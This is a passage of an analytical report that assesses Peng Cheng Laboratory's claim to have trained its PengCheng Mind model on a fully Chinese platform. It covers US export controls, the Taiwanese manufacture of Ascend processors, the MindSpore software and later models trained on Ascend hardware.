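Kaiyuan-2B appears unrelated to PengCheng Mind. Luo and colleagues started from the design of Qwen3-1.7B and used Qwen's vocabulary of 151,936 tokens, three times the size of PengCheng Mind's. They assembled their data from public collections, and they cite neither PengCheng Mind nor PanGu-α. Training took about a seventieth as much computation as PengCheng Mind's. Kaiyuan-2B is good evidence that a team can train a respectable small model on the same chips, but its scores don't show how well the 200B model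 would perform.

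## How far the model was independent of foreign technology

鹏城实验室 (Peng Cheng Laboratory) says on its main model page that it developed and trained PengCheng Mind entirely on a "fully autonomous, secure and controllable" Chinese platform, and that it hopes the model will help spread that platform.

The laboratory calls the platform both "autonomous and controllable" (自主可控) and "Chinese" (国产). The first term is a stock phrase in Chinese technology policy for systems that foreigners cannot switch off or withhold, while 国产 literally means "produced in the country". A platform can be under Chinese control without being made in China, and the page doesn't define either term or list the suppliers.

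### US export controls

In May 2019 the US Department of Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security put Huawei on its Entity List (*Addition of Entities to the Entity List*, 2019). American companies then needed a licence to sell to Huawei, but Huawei could still design chips with American software and pay factories outside the United States to make them on American machines. By May 2020 the department had concluded that the listing had some effect but missed its goals, according to CSIS, a Washington think tank.

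That month the department extended the licence requirement to chips that foreign factories made from Huawei's designs with certain American equipment. The announcement, the US Department of Commerce's *Commerce Addresses Huawei's Efforts to Undermine Entity List*, gave factories 120 days, until about mid-September, to deliver chips already in production. In August 2020 a further rule, described in the department's *Commerce Department Further Restricts Huawei Access to U.S. Technology*, covered any foreign chip made with American software or technology if Huawei was a party to the deal. This stopped Huawei from avoiding the controls by buying other companies' chips, such as memory.

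Later controls applied to all of China. In October 2022 the US government restricted China's ability to buy or make certain high-end chips (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items*, 2022). It tightened these rules on 17 October 2023 (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors*, 2023), at about the time the laboratory reported its first trillion tokens. Neither rule could remove processors that had been in Cloud Brain II since 2020, but the growing shortage of Nvidia chips made a Chinese alternative more valuable.

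The US Bureau of Industry and Security added the laboratory itself to the Entity List on 6 January 2025, more than a year after the laboratory released the model. *Revisions to the Entity List* (2025) requires a licence to supply the laboratory with anything subject to US export rules, and officials will normally refuse one. The bureau accuses the laboratory and six other Chinese institutions of acquiring or trying to acquire American goods in support of military modernisation. It also links the group to work such as hypersonic weapons, but doesn't specify which institution did what. MERICS points to the laboratory's cyber range, a simulated network that the Chinese military reportedly uses to practise attacks. If the bureau is right about the purchases, the laboratory was still seeking American technology for some of its work, though not necessarily for PengCheng Mind.

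### Who made the processors

Huawei's subsidiary HiSilicon designed the Ascend 910, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Huawei unveiled the chip before Nvidia's A100 and advertised similar performance, although CSET judges that it fell short in practice. The design work may have involved American technology. In May 2020 the US Department of Commerce said that Huawei was still using American software to design semiconductors, but it did not name particular chips.

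HiSilicon has no factories, so the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC made the main die, which does the arithmetic, on a 7-nanometre process. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC* dates this production from 2019 to September 2020. Li reports in *TSMC flags potential Huawei chip violation to US, raising export control concerns* that TSMC says it stopped supplying Huawei in September 2020. Cloud Brain II moved into its building in Shenzhen that same month.

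The successor chip, the 910B, first appeared in technical documents in October 2022, and CSET believes that SMIC, a Chinese chipmaker, manufactured it. Gao has said that Cloud Brain II uses the 910A. If PengCheng Mind was trained on that cluster, as seems likely, TSMC almost certainly made the dies.

The cluster used only 4,096 AI processors. CSET calculated that a standard wafer, the silicon disc on which factories make chips, has room for 120 of these dies, so the cluster would have needed 35 wafers if every die worked, or about 70 if half did. An order of that size was easy to fill before the deadline, so the cluster shows little about whether China could produce such processors in quantity.

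Each processor also has four stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which hold the model's parameters close to the die so that it can read them quickly. CSET infers from the memory's speed that it is HBM2, while Tom's Hardware lists the newer HBM2E. Neither names the manufacturer, but the South Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix dominated the supply of such memory in 2019, so it was probably foreign too.

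### Servers, software and published methods

The laboratory's main model page lists EulerOS-aarch64 as the operating system. The suffix means the servers' CPUs use an instruction set from Arm, a British company. The CPUs are probably from Huawei's Kunpeng line. Huawei supplied the cluster's Atlas 900 systems, but the page doesn't list the parts of the servers or the network, so the origin of their smaller components is unknown.

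The software supports the laboratory's claim much better. Most developers train models with PyTorch, a framework that Meta created, on top of CUDA, Nvidia's software for programming its chips. PengCheng Mind instead used Huawei's MindSpore framework and chip software. Zheng and colleagues, who trained their programming model on the same generation of processors, reported "numerous unknown technical and engineering challenges" because both Ascend and MindSpore were relatively new. To speed up training, they had to combine small operations into larger ones.

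Some of the remaining software came from abroad. The laboratory's instructions call for Python and recommend installing MindSpore through Docker, an American packaging tool. EulerOS is a version of Linux. But anyone can keep a copy of these open-source programs and continue to use them, so they give foreign governments little leverage.

The same is true of published research. Researchers at Google introduced the Transformer, and a team at Stanford developed flash attention. The *Technical Report of TeleChat2, TeleChat2.5 and T1* (2025), which describes another family of models trained with MindSpore, cites a paper by Shoeybi and others at Nvidia for the method of splitting the matrices within each layer. Foreign developers have also borrowed from China, for example by using rotary position encoding, which came from a company in Shenzhen. Chinese developers can use all of these methods without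 anyone's permission, so their origin is a poor reason to reject the laboratory's claim.

### Using the processors and replacing them

The best argument for the laboratory's independence is that it needed no Nvidia chip and no American framework for a run of about 1.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The run took place about three years after TSMC stopped deliveries, and by then no foreign supplier could halt it. Zhang Pingan, the head of Huawei Cloud, made a similar case for Ascend and MindSpore in July 2023. Deng reported in *Huawei taps into computing power shortage in China* that Zhang told reporters Chinese companies were paying high prices and waiting a long time for Nvidia processors, and that Huawei hoped "to offer an alternative". Zhang was selling the product, but PengCheng Mind is evidence that it could handle a very large training run.

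The main objection is that a country has not secured its supply of computing power if it cannot replace the chips. Wilbur Ross, then the US commerce secretary, argued in May 2020 that Huawei's effort to make its technology Chinese was "still dependent on U.S. technologies". CSET calls only the later 910B "a true Chinese-made alternative". Neither Ross nor CSET was discussing PengCheng Mind, but the objection applies to it. Without an American licence, Huawei could not have ordered another 4,096 of the original processors from TSMC in 2023 and could only have drawn on existing stock. Asia Times notes that Chinese media never reported a shortage of Ascend 910 chips, so the stock may have been large, but its size is unknown.

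The laboratory's claim is therefore fair if it refers to control over the training run. But it is wrong, or at least very misleading, to say that China produced the whole platform, because the hardest component to make came from Taiwan.

### Cloud Brain I, Cloud Brain III and the 2026 prize

The laboratory's first cluster, Cloud Brain I, used Nvidia chips and had a speed of 120 petaflops. Gao gave these details at a forum in November 2023, according to China Economic Review's *Huawei chip chosen by state-backed lab to power AI computer*. The laboratory therefore changed suppliers when it moved to Ascend processors in 2020, before the United States restricted sales of advanced Nvidia chips to China.

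At the same forum, Gao announced Cloud Brain III, which would use Huawei's newer Ascend 910C processors and reach up to 16,000 petaflops. Caixin's *State-Backed Lab Picks Huawei Chip to Power Mega AI Computer in China* (2023) quotes a prediction that the cluster "will probably be the world's largest" AI computing platform. The laboratory expected to open it around late 2024 or early 2025. CSET reports that Huawei originally intended the 910C to have twice the performance of the 910B, which would be about 800 teraflops. At that speed, the cluster would need 20,000 processors, nearly five times as many as Cloud Brain II.

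Cloud Brain III ranked first in the June 2026 storage ranking, so it was running by then, but the ranking does not show whether the system reached 16,000 petaflops.

After the Cloud Brain project won a national prize in July 2026, 熊's newspaper report called Cloud Brain II the first very large AI computing system made entirely in China and credited the project with ending the country's dependence on others for high-end AI computing. The description of Cloud Brain II as entirely Chinese conflicts with the evidence about TSMC. The report also says that the design guided 25 computing centres, that Chinese companies have built more than ten Ascend clusters of 10,000 processors each, and that over a million of the relevant chips have shipped. If correct, these figures show that the cluster's design spread widely, which is a more substantial achievement than a single model. The report names iFlytek's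 Spark and China Mobile's Jiutian among the models that benefited, but not PengCheng Mind.

### Later models trained on Ascend processors

Three later models are better evidence of what Ascend hardware can do. The two most recent are mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a small part of the network, so they do far less arithmetic per token than a dense model of the same total size.

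| Model | Total parameters | Used per token | Ascend processors | Published test results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PengCheng Mind (2023) | 201 billion | 201 billion | 3,456 | None found |
| Pangu Ultra (2025) | 135 billion | 135 billion | 8,192 | Developer's tests, with rivals |
| openPangu-2.0-Pro (July 2026) | 505 billion | 18 billion | Number unknown | Developer's tests, without rivals |
| Xing4.1-Preview (November 2026) | 285 billion | 17 billion | 8,192 | Independent ranking |

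Huawei trained Pangu Ultra on 13.2 trillion tokens, which by the standard estimate took about 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, six times as much as PengCheng Mind. *Pangu Ultra* reports a utilisation of 52 per cent. Much of the gain came from changing the pipeline so that each processor handled six short runs of layers instead of one long run, which let it start work sooner. This cut the share of time that processors were idle from about 30 per cent to 7 per cent.

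Before it was trained to follow instructions, the model scored 90.3 per cent on C-Eval, slightly above the 89.2 of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. Some of its other scores are questionable. On RACE-High, an English reading test, it scored 97.0 per cent, while the three rival models scored between 50 and 57. Huawei's training text included the company's own question banks, and material that resembled the tests may have raised the results, though outsiders can at least examine the scores.

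Pangu Ultra is weaker evidence of independence in software because Huawei trained it with MindSpeed and Nvidia's open-source Megatron framework. The hardware was also newer than PengCheng Mind's. Each processor had 64 gigabytes of memory, which is twice as much as the 910A had and matches CSET's specifications for most versions of the 910B.

Huawei released the parameters of openPangu-2.0-Pro on 31 July 2026. The model was trained on about 34 trillion tokens, according to Zhidx's *5050亿参数！余承东开源盘古新模型，"世界第一"还有些距离* (2026). Because it uses few of its parameters at a time, its pretraining took only about twice as much computation as PengCheng Mind's. In its technical report, Huawei gives no scores for competing models and acknowledges that its model is clearly behind the best of them on complex software engineering.

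Xing4.1-Preview, from the state-owned operator China Telecom, is the closest test of the platform the laboratory was promoting, because its developers also used MindSpore. They released the parameters, and in November 2026 the model came third for programming on SuperCLUE, an outside benchmark, with 73.3 points. It tied for third on agent tasks, in which a model carries out a series of actions, with 96.2 points, 0.4 behind the leader. These figures come from QbitAI's *8192张昇腾训出285B大模型！权重开源，32页训练手册全公开* (2026).

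China Telecom's report, *TeleChat to Xing4* (2026), also describes the hardware's weaknesses. The 910C multiplies large tables of numbers quickly but is relatively slow at simpler operations and at moving data to and from memory. The team therefore chose 45 wide layers over 60 narrower ones, which raised training speed by about 10 per cent. It also replaced the pipeline with a scheme that spreads the parameters across closely connected processors and gathers those for each layer when needed. This raised training speed by another 16.1 per cent.

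Some problems appeared mainly on large clusters. Background programs on the servers competed with the training software for CPU time, and one late server could hold up many others. Separating the two improved speed by 1 to 2 per cent on 512 Ascend processors and by 5 to 10 per cent on 8,192. In a livestream that QbitAI covered, the team said the cluster's availability was above 96 per cent and that recovery from failures now took minutes instead of three hours.

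The engineers also said that the change of software was so hard because almost all academic experience is with CUDA, so they had to reproduce every step themselves in a Chinese framework. They are now training a trillion-parameter model and have found some faults that were invisible at 285 billion. At one stage the larger model had a lower loss than the smaller one but did worse on tests. The team traced this to small numerical differences between the training and inference software.

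### Where the newer processors come from

These models show that developers can train competitive systems on Ascend processors, and in Xing4.1-Preview's case with MindSpore too, but not that China can make the processors without foreign help. Bloomberg Government's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025) reports that TechInsights, a Canadian research firm, took apart several samples of the 910C and found dies from TSMC and parts from Samsung and SK Hynix. The firm had earlier found a TSMC component in a 910B, the chip that CSET had described as Chinese-made.

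SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research company, estimates in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* that Huawei obtained more than 2.9 million Ascend dies from TSMC in violation of export controls. Tom's Hardware puts the number at two million. SemiAnalysis also estimates that Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascend processors in 2024, mostly 910Bs, and 805,000 in 2025, of which 653,000 were 910Cs. A 910B has one main die and a 910C has two, so the two years' shipments required at most about 2.2 million dies. By SemiAnalysis's estimate, the TSMC dies alone could have covered all of these shipments, although SMIC made some of the dies used. The million chips in the prize announcement are therefore not proof of domestic manufacture.

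SMIC's production is still real progress since 2020. CSET found that the 910B had a higher peak speed than the original chip but only 20 to 25 working cores, down from 30 to 32, probably because of poor yields or limited factory capacity. But SMIC's factories rely on imported machines, and SemiAnalysis, quoted in Wccftech's *Huawei Is Still Reportedly Sourcing Chips From TSMC*, sees "a big reliance on foreign industry" for memory, wafers and manufacturing equipment.
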